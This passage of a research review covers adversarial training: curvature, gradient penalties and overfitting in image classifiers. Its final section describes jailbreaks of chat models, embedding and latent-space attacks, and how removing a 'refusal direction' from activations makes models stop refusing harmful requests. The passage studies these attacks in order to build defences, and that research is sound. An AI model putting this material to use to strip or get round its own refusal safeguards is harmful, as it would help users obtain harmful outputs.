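This resembles the common penalty that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the loss, so its effect shrinks once the classifier is confident. If ε‖w‖₁ is 0.3, the attack raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.74 for an image with y(w·x + b) = 0.2, but only from 0.007 to 0.009 for an image with a value of 5. Adversarial training is therefore influenced most by images near the decision boundary.

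Shaham and colleagues described the goal for networks in general as local stability, where the loss stays low throughout a small region around each training image. They treated the loss as linear near the image, using its gradient there. Under this approximation, an ℓ∞ attacker raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and an ℓ2 attacker raises it by ε times the gradient's length. If the approximation were exact, adversarial training would be equivalent to penalizing the size of the gradient. A similar equivalence holds in linear regression, where fitting the model against the worst data errors of a limited size gives the same solution as adding a penalty on the weights.

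For deep networks, the linear approximation is only partly right. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions usually lie in different linear pieces, with more boundaries between pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a function can cross many pieces and stay nearly straight if its slope changes little at each boundary.

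In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. If the loss were linear, the two attacks would have worked equally well. The slope at the image is evidently enough to cause most of the errors, but PGD also exploits changes in the slope.

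### Slope, curvature and margins

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The second term is the change that the slope predicts, and the third is the effect of curvature. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side for one harmful δ, so it acts on all the terms at once.

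To see which terms change, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. They measured curvature by how much the gradient changed over a short distance, because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero within each linear piece. Curvature fell sharply, and the decision boundary moved further from the images. After this training, accuracy at 4/255 was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The gap between the attacks is small, as one would expect if the loss were nearly linear.

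The benefit of low curvature does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, because a linear function is fragile only if it is steep. If the slope is small at the image, low curvature keeps it small nearby.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also related these quantities to the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the answer changes, and let ν be the largest curvature in any direction. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer has length

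(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this distance is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. With almost no curvature, the distance is c/‖g‖, so halving the gradient doubles the margin. A network can therefore widen its margins by classifying images more confidently, reducing its gradient or reducing its curvature.

The formula assumes two classes and a loss that the expansion describes well. When the gradient and the direction of largest curvature differ, the derivation gives only upper and lower bounds. The formula therefore fits the adversarially trained network better than the standard one, because the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.90 in the adversarially trained network and 0.43 in the standard one.

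### Penalties instead of adversarial examples

A smoother loss could be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the cause of robustness. Several groups tested this by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images.

| Penalty | What it keeps small |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | The sum of the absolute values of g |
| CURE | The change in g over a short step in the FGSM direction, which measures curvature |
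| LLR | The largest gap within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation L(x) + g·δ, and usually the size of g·δ at that point |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE. Qin, Martens and colleagues introduced LLR in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). They called the largest gap γ and proved that an attack can change the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the gradient penalty, which needs no perturbed images.

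The next table compares each penalty with adversarial training, in per cent. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Penalty and network | Clean accuracy, penalty | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
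| CURE, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Gradient, Swin, ImageNet | 77.8 | 77.2 | 51.6 | 56.1 |
| Gradient, ResNet-50 with ReLU, ImageNet | 16.9 | 59.5 | 6.8 | 31.6 |
| Gradient, ResNet-50 with GeLU, ImageNet | 60.3 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| LLR, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| LLR, ResNet-152, ImageNet | 72.7 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 39.7 |

These networks do seem robust. The WideResNet trained with CURE kept 44.5% accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain its result. With the gradient penalty, the Swin transformer reached 92% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves, using about 63% of the computation.

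The failure with ReLU helps explain why earlier gradient penalties had given disappointing results. To reduce the gradient, training has to calculate how it changes with the weights, but the slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, robust accuracy rose by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had already described a gradient penalty that came within about 5% of adversarial training in less than half the training time.

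LLR did better than adversarial training in both comparisons, but it is a less direct test. It uses gradient ascent to search the whole budget for the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate, so it still trains on perturbed images chosen to be difficult. Its advantage also disappeared on ImageNet at a large budget of 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

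### What the remaining gap implies

The Swin transformer's results at smaller budgets suggest that the gap comes from curvature, which the gradient penalty does not directly control. The penalty fell short of adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. In the expansion, curvature's effect on the loss grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so a gap caused by curvature should widen faster than the budget, as this one does. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarial network only for 4/255, and training for a smaller budget might have given it a larger lead at that budget.

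Adversarial training probably gets most of its robustness from a shallow slope near each image, and the rest from controlling the loss further out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly suggest that CURE may miss effects beyond the second-order term, though they add that their settings may not have been the best.

Adversarial training and gradient penalties still don't produce the same function. The adversarially trained Swin transformer had mostly large gradients on the clean images it got wrong, while many of the gradient-penalised network's gradients were small. The direction of the gradient matters too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy without any penalty on gradient size.

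None of this shows how a network makes its loss smoother. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector, so setting a fragile input's weight to zero reduces the slope. In Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network, removing the dense mixtures would also reduce the slope, and so would removing interference between overlapping features. The success of the penalties is therefore compatible with all of these explanations.

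### When single-step training collapses

Adversarial training doesn't always make the loss smoother. A network trained on single-step attacks can gain robustness for many epochs and then lose all of it within one epoch. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. The network loses robustness on the training images too, so it has overfitted to the attack rather than the images.

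Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there. The collapse came around epoch 23:

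| Measure | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the loss is curved, FGSM can miss a nearby point where the loss is higher. As a simplified example, suppose that moving an image t levels in the FGSM direction raises the loss by t(8 − t)/4. The loss is rising at t = 0, so FGSM moves the full eight levels. But at t = 8 the curvature has cancelled the effect of the initial slope, and the loss is back at its starting value. PGD, moving two levels at a time, stops at t = 4, where the loss has risen by 4. FGSM training uses only the point at t = 8, so it misses this increase.

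The number of attack steps used in training therefore matters a great deal. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% robust accuracy and a very jagged loss (γ around 10). Training with four steps raised robust accuracy to 45.9% and lowered γ to around 0.1, and sixteen steps added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy over four.

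Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause in the weights of a very small network, with one convolutional layer and four filters, that collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a kind of edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, most of its output was below the ReLU threshold, but a little noise pushed nearly half of the values above it, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

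### Preventing the collapse

Starting FGSM from a random point often delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this is because a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. *Fast is better than free* had suggested that a random start works by making the adversarial examples more varied, but PGD training also worked normally when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every pixel to change by the full budget, so variety wasn't essential.

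They then added a penalty, GradAlign, equal to 1 minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 16/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. This is good evidence that the change in the shape of the loss helps cause the collapse. Other researchers have since tried many remedies that need less computation, including stronger noise and step sizes that adapt during training, according to *SORA* (2026).

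The smoothness of the loss and the robustness disappear together in the collapse, which is consistent with a link between them. But the collapse also shows that lowering the loss on adversarial examples doesn't always make the function smoother. The effect depends on whether the attack can still find the points where the loss is high.

### Which features survive

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) investigated why a network's loss becomes curved. They added a faint pattern of coarse light and dark areas to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. FGSM training with a budget of 4/255 or 6/255 didn't collapse on the original images, but it collapsed when the added pattern was about as strong as the budget. Much weaker patterns had no effect, and much stronger ones were enough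 for robust classification by themselves.

The networks were tested on images with the right pattern, no pattern or another class's pattern to find out what they had learned. In this test, the pattern's strength was 8/255 and the budget was 6/255.

| Training | What the network used |
|---|---|
| Standard | The added pattern only |
| PGD | The pattern and the original image |
| FGSM, before the collapse | The pattern and the original image |
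| FGSM, after the collapse | The pattern only |

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse happens because the network takes a shortcut. Combining the easy pattern with harder, more robust features requires a more non-linear function, so curvature rises at first under both PGD and FGSM training. PGD finds the high-loss points this curvature creates, and training on them limits the curvature. FGSM misses them, and the curvature ends up about 100 times as high as with PGD. Once FGSM no longer produces effective attacks, the network is effectively training on clean images and relies on the easy pattern again.

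In a further test, they removed from the photographs everything that overlapped with the added patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two sources of information. Curvature stayed low, and none of the tested settings led to a collapse.

It is less clear which features play this role in ordinary photographs. Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at 8/255 and raised the final robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0% to 47.0%. At 16/255 it made no difference, so fine detail can't be the whole cause. Wei and colleagues found that after the collapse, their network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

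*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the collapsed network has learned to use the attack's perturbation as a clue to the label. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. In this account, the perturbation is the trigger, and the network processes it along a separate pathway from ordinary image content.

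As evidence, they report that collapsed networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as clean ones. They also prevented the collapse by penalizing unusually large or small weights, which was meant to block the second pathway. But on test images, one collapsed network was 80.8% accurate without an attack and 76.6% under FGSM. These figures are also consistent with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' proposal that the attack has stopped working.

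### Two solutions with similar training losses

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compared a collapsing network with a running average of its recent weights. Within 100 training batches, the current weights' accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

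Pan then moved in steps from the averaged weights to the current ones, making new FGSM examples at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but when the current weights came from after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The robust and fragile networks therefore have nearly the same training loss, although one resists PGD and the other resists only FGSM.

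Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift that the training loss does not correct. The shortcut described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggests a stronger pull towards the fragile solution. Pan also found that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, which partly supports this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double, which should also lower the training loss considerably, so Pan's description may apply only to the beginning of the collapse.

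The collapse was also more gradual than it looks from one epoch to the next. Agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the sharp drop in robustness. Images with the smallest margins tended to fail first, and images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network. A three-step PGD attack did not reveal the collapse at all. Robust accuracy measured with that attack rose to 86%, while ten steps of PGD broke the network.

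## How does the mechanism form and decay during training?

A network can lose robustness during training even when it trains against a strong multi-step attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This happens more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training.

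### An early peak

The table gives robust accuracy on test images under PGD, converted from the error rates that Rice and colleagues reported.

| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked just after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update). Smoother schedules gave lower peaks and didn't prevent the decline. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but their accuracy also declined afterward. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone did better than stopping early.

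Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training in older comparisons seems to have come from the choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at some point in training). When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early, at its peak, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the original TRADES paper reported for TRADES.

The decline in robust accuracy does not show up in clean accuracy. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a CIFAR-10 run in which robust accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9% after its peak, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%.

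### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues looked for changes inside the network at the peak. They distinguished class-specific features from cross-class features, which help to recognise more than one class. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10.

Their measurement uses the last layer, where the logit for class i is a sum over the final activations g₁ to g_n, each multiplied by a weight. They keep the terms of this sum separate:

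A_i(x) = (g₁(x) · W_i1, g₂(x) · W_i2, …, g_n(x) · W_in)

This is the attribution vector, and each entry is one activation's contribution to the logit. They average it over the attacked test images of each class, then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of different classes. Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of these similarities, with negative values counted as zero. With ten classes the maximum is 90, because each of the 45 pairs is counted twice.

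Suppose a network has one activation each for wheels, a rounded roof and a cargo bed. If the attribution vectors are (2, 1, 0) for "automobile" and (2, 0, 1) for "truck", their similarity is 0.8. If the contribution of the wheels then shrinks to 0.5 in both vectors, the similarity falls to 0.2.

Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108. The similarities between classes grew until about the same time and then faded. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy for three training budgets.

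| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At the larger budgets, the network gained fewer shared features, later lost fewer, and lost less robust accuracy. At 2/255, there was little robust overfitting and the similarities hardly changed. Wei and colleagues found the same decline between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget, and in a small vision transformer. After catastrophic overfitting, CAS was only 2.1.

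They also made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the score for the correct class. For one attacked picture of a car, the best checkpoint used most of the car, including a wheel. The last checkpoint used only the curved roof and misclassified the picture. Many of their other examples show a similar pattern, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some do not.

### Why training might discard a useful feature

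Training usually uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Wheels raise the logits for both "automobile" and "truck", but when the image shows a car, the loss penalises any probability given to "truck". This hardly matters early in training, because the loss is high and wheels help rule out cats and birds. Wei and colleagues propose that once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. This lowers the loss on the training images but leaves less evidence for classifying new images under attack.

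Soft labels spread some probability over other classes. They often come from knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of another network, called the teacher. If the teacher gives a car a 10% probability of being a truck, the wheels' effect on the "truck" logit is no longer simply an error. When Wei and colleagues used distillation, CAS barely changed between the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was mild.

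They support the idea with a small model that has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, while an absent one is zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the exclusive features and w₂ to the shared ones. It minimises the average amount by which the strongest wrong class outscores the right one under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, plus a penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). The best weights are

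w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or 0 if this is negative

The extra term arises because each class has two shared features, and only the weaker one helps distinguish the class from its strongest competitor. This weaker feature is on average σ/√π below the mean. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features once ε exceeds 0.36.

Wei and colleagues also prove that dropping the shared features makes the classifier less robust. At ε = 0.4, a classifier that uses only exclusive features ranks the right class above a given rival 66% of the time under attack. Giving the shared features equal weight raises this to 71%, because it adds a second noisy piece of evidence. Soft labels also help the network keep its shared features, up to ε = 0.41 if the labels move 10% of the weight in the loss to the other classes.

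But the model doesn't reproduce robust overfitting. Its threshold depends on the size of the attack, not on training time. If w₂ starts at zero, gradient descent with small steps either raises it steadily to its final value or leaves it at zero, so it never rises and then falls. The model also averages over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set, so training and test accuracy can't diverge. It also penalizes shared features for a different reason than in the wheels example. A feature shared by two classes cancels out when the classifier compares them, so the penalty comes from the feature's random variation.

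### Cause or correlation?

Wei and colleagues describe "a clear correlation" between shared features and robustness, but elsewhere they call the loss of these features a key factor in robust overfitting. Their experiments don't establish the second claim, because none of them directly changed the network's use of shared features while leaving the rest of training alone. Soft labels change that use, but they could also reduce overfitting in other ways.

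Their table also limits how much CAS can explain. At 8/255, the last checkpoint's CAS is a little over half that of the network at epoch 10, yet its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher. Shared features might account for some of the decline after the peak, but other changes evidently matter more over the whole run.

A low score is also ambiguous, because each entry in an attribution vector is an activation multiplied by a last-layer weight. An entry shrinks if the network stops detecting wheels, but also if the last layer stops using a wheel detector that still works. Carletti and colleagues found unused information of this kind in robust networks when they retrained the last layer. Retraining the last layer of Wei and colleagues' final checkpoint would help show whether the shared features are gone or just unused.

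### Memorising the training images

A rival explanation is that the network begins to memorise individual training images. Dong and colleagues first checked that networks have enough capacity for this by giving CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the images. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. PGD training failed, apparently because its gradients were too unstable at the start, but it succeeded when the researchers started with clean images and gradually introduced attacked ones.

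Dong and colleagues argue that, with correct labels, the problem comes from images close to a decision boundary. An attacked version of such an image may warrant a less confident prediction, but its one-hot label trains the network towards full confidence, which it can reach only by memorising the label. The hard images were largely the same for two networks trained from different random starts. The networks' rankings of all the training images by loss under attack had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. When the researchers penalised the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions, the fall in robust accuracy after the peak shrank from 7.7 points to 1.0.

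Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked why a network would memorise attacked training images and still classify new clean ones well. One way a network can do both is to act as an ordinary accurate classifier, except within a small ball around each training image, where it always outputs that image's label. For N images with D input values each, storing these balls takes only about N × D extra parameters. A classifier that is robust on new images may, in the worst case, need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D.

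They also proved that adversarial training can arrive at such a solution. In their artificial data, one patch of each input contains a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The weights on the signal grow first, but their growth stalls because the attack removes almost all of the signal and what remains has little effect on the weights. The network then lowers its loss by fitting the particular noise in each training input. In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network's final robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on test data, while its clean accuracy on test data was 98.5%.

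In the simulation, the signal's strength and the attacker's budget are both 10. An attacker can therefore erase the signal completely, so no classifier could be robust on new inputs. The proof assumes a budget only slightly below the signal's strength.

Lee and Chung provide better evidence because they changed the suspected cause. They identified "unlearnable" CIFAR-10 training images, which all 60 of their robust ResNet-18s got wrong, and easy ones, which all 60 got right. They then built new training sets by replacing up to 20% of the easy images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew worse as the share of unlearnable images rose, but not when the network learned from a teacher that was unsure about those images, so the loss of easy images can't be the explanation.

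The choice of teacher made a large difference. The table shows averages over five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. Entropy measures the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

| Teacher's entropy | Fall in robust accuracy after the peak | Final robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 7.2 points | 40.7% |
| 1.882 | 0.5 points | 50.6% |

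Across a collection of public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. Lee and Chung explain this with a two-layer network that can't represent one of the robust features in its data. A confident teacher forces the network to fit the images with that feature by memorising their noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to overpower the feature that the network did learn.

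The two explanations differ about what happens to the useful features. Wei and colleagues argue that the network discards some of them. In both memorisation proofs, the network keeps the useful feature it has learned, and the damage comes from what it adds or fails to add. The experiments with soft labels don't distinguish between the explanations, because a very confident teacher's labels are nearly one-hot and should also discourage shared features. Wei and colleagues also include memorisation in their account. I don't think the evidence rules out either explanation, but only memorisation is supported by an experiment that manipulated the training images.

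Memorisation is not always harmful, however. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack.

 The guarantee in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) fails once the perturbations become too large.

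### Following networks across epochs

Ismalej and colleagues recorded how small MNIST networks represented the same 1,000 test images after each of 50 training epochs. They used M-PHATE to draw each network's history as one map, with a point for every image at every epoch. In the first hidden layer, the points moved fairly steadily from epoch to epoch. In the second, their paths were hard to follow, especially in networks trained with large budgets.

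These maps are only visual, and the study took its measurements from finished networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, the one that lost the least accuracy under its own attack also had the least stable activations, probably because that attack was very weak. At the largest budget, only 30% of that network's attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours, averaged over the study's three attacks. The study doesn't report robust accuracy for each epoch, so it can't show whether representations become less stable as robust overfitting sets in.

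### What the last checkpoint leaves out

In Wei and colleagues' run, the network's CAS was 25.6 at epoch 108, well above the scores of standard networks, but only 9.0 at the last checkpoint. Someone who studied only the last checkpoint might conclude that adversarial training discourages shared features. A circuit recovered from that checkpoint would likewise reflect the network after its decline. Two studies of "the robust network" can disagree simply because one stopped training at the peak and the other continued past it.

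Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models are "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and that a science of AI has to explain why training produces a behaviour. An explanation of one network's weights may not hold when the same training is run with a different random seed, but an explanation of the training process could apply to every network it produces. They also cite evidence that a language model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will have memorised by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models are.

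Studying a network's training history may also prevent mistakes about the finished network. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports Naomi Saphra's argument that explanations based only on the final model can be biased, for instance by missing vestigial parts that mattered earlier in training. *ExPLAIND* (2025) traces a network's behaviour jointly to its components, data and training steps. In a small transformer that learned modular addition, this revealed a late phase in which the input and output layers aligned with a representation that had formed earlier.

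One argument against needing the training history is that a finished network's output depends only on its weights and its input, so two networks with identical weights would behave identically however they were trained. To find out whether a component is vestigial, a researcher can disable it and see whether the output changes. Even Biderman and colleagues grant that explaining why a finished model gave a particular output has some use, though they consider it scientifically limited.

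In principle, a robust network's weights are enough to establish how it resists an attack, but not whether adversarial training cleaned up an old feature or learned a new one, because that is a question about how the network changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that comparing checkpoints can help to identify mechanisms and to choose between competing explanations. The checkpoints at epochs 108 and 200 would suit such a comparison well, because they share an architecture, a dataset and their first 108 epochs, but robust accuracy is about five points lower at epoch 200. A proposed mechanism of robustness should therefore be measurably weaker in the later checkpoint.

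## What does adversarial training change inside a language model?

Most adversarial training of chat models aims to make them keep refusing harmful requests when users disguise them. A prompt that gets around this refusal is called a jailbreak. Researchers have found clear differences in the activations behind refusal before and after such training. It is much less certain whether the training removes the unwanted behaviour or only blocks it more reliably.

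### Perturbing vectors instead of words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then adds an update to the numbers at every token position. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final values.

PGD moves an input in small steps, but there is no small step from one word to another. An attacker who works with text has to search through combinations of tokens, and their number grows exponentially with length. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, note that a common search method needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single adversarial example. They left the words alone and perturbed the embeddings. A prompt with tokens v₁ to v_n becomes

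E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

where E(v) is a token's embedding. They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length and took ten gradient steps. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real words.

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ to the request x most likely. Training then minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

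where y is a refusal, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is a helpful answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely despite the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third term, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Training this way took 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched over tokens.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream inside the model instead. Deeper layers represent a prompt more abstractly, so a perturbation there might stand for many different wordings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers at once and combined this with embedding perturbations in Llama 3 8B. Averaged over six kinds of test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded was 19.6% for the original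 model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after the combined training. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embedding vectors should protect a model against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems given in the prompt. They proved an upper bound on the error under an input attack, which falls as the embedding budget, the limit on the size of the perturbations used in training, grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If it stretches one direction tenfold, an input change of 0.1 becomes an embedding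 change of 1, which may exceed the training budget.

The theory is about linear regression, which is very different from refusing a request, but it led Fu and Wang to add a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. In tests on six language models, the penalty improved the balance between robustness and usefulness.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in chat models, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. To compute it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations h for each set at one layer and token position. The refusal direction is the difference:

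r = average of h over harmful requests − average of h over harmless requests

For example, if the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), r is (2, 0). Removing this direction from an activation of (2.5, 0.7) leaves (0, 0.7). When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones.

Jailbreaks seem to work in much the same way. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared activations with and without four kinds of jailbreak in three models. All four moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. This result is stronger evidence than the similarity in direction because it comes from changing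 the suspected cause.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* describes one 2025 study that found families of directions that could control refusal, and another that separated refusal from the recognition of harm. In the second study, a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that different directions produced the same refusal rate but different styles of refusal.

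However, these extra directions don't act as backups. When Coalson and Hong (2026) removed one direction from each of four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, harmful requests succeeded far more often in all four.

### Refusal after latent training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first had only the developer's supervised safety tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses. The second had further training with perturbations to the embeddings, and the third had further training with perturbations to the residual stream at the fourth layer.

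They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and, within each pair, subtracted the last token's activations at layer 14 of 32. They then applied singular value decomposition to these differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Share of the first component | Share of the second component |
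|---|---|---|
| Supervised safety tuning | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| With embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| With latent training | about 54% | about 20% |

After latent adversarial training, two components accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how the model represents refusal. Most of the change was in the second component, whose share quadrupled. Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions instead.

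Latent training had a mixed effect on robustness. When Abbas and colleagues removed a refusal direction computed from the original model, the latent-trained model held up somewhat better than the original. It did worse than the embedding-trained model when they removed each model's own direction. They also describe it as more vulnerable than the original in this second test, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that difference may be due to chance. Removing the direction computed from the latent-trained model did the most damage in all three models, which suggests that latent training made refusal easier to locate.

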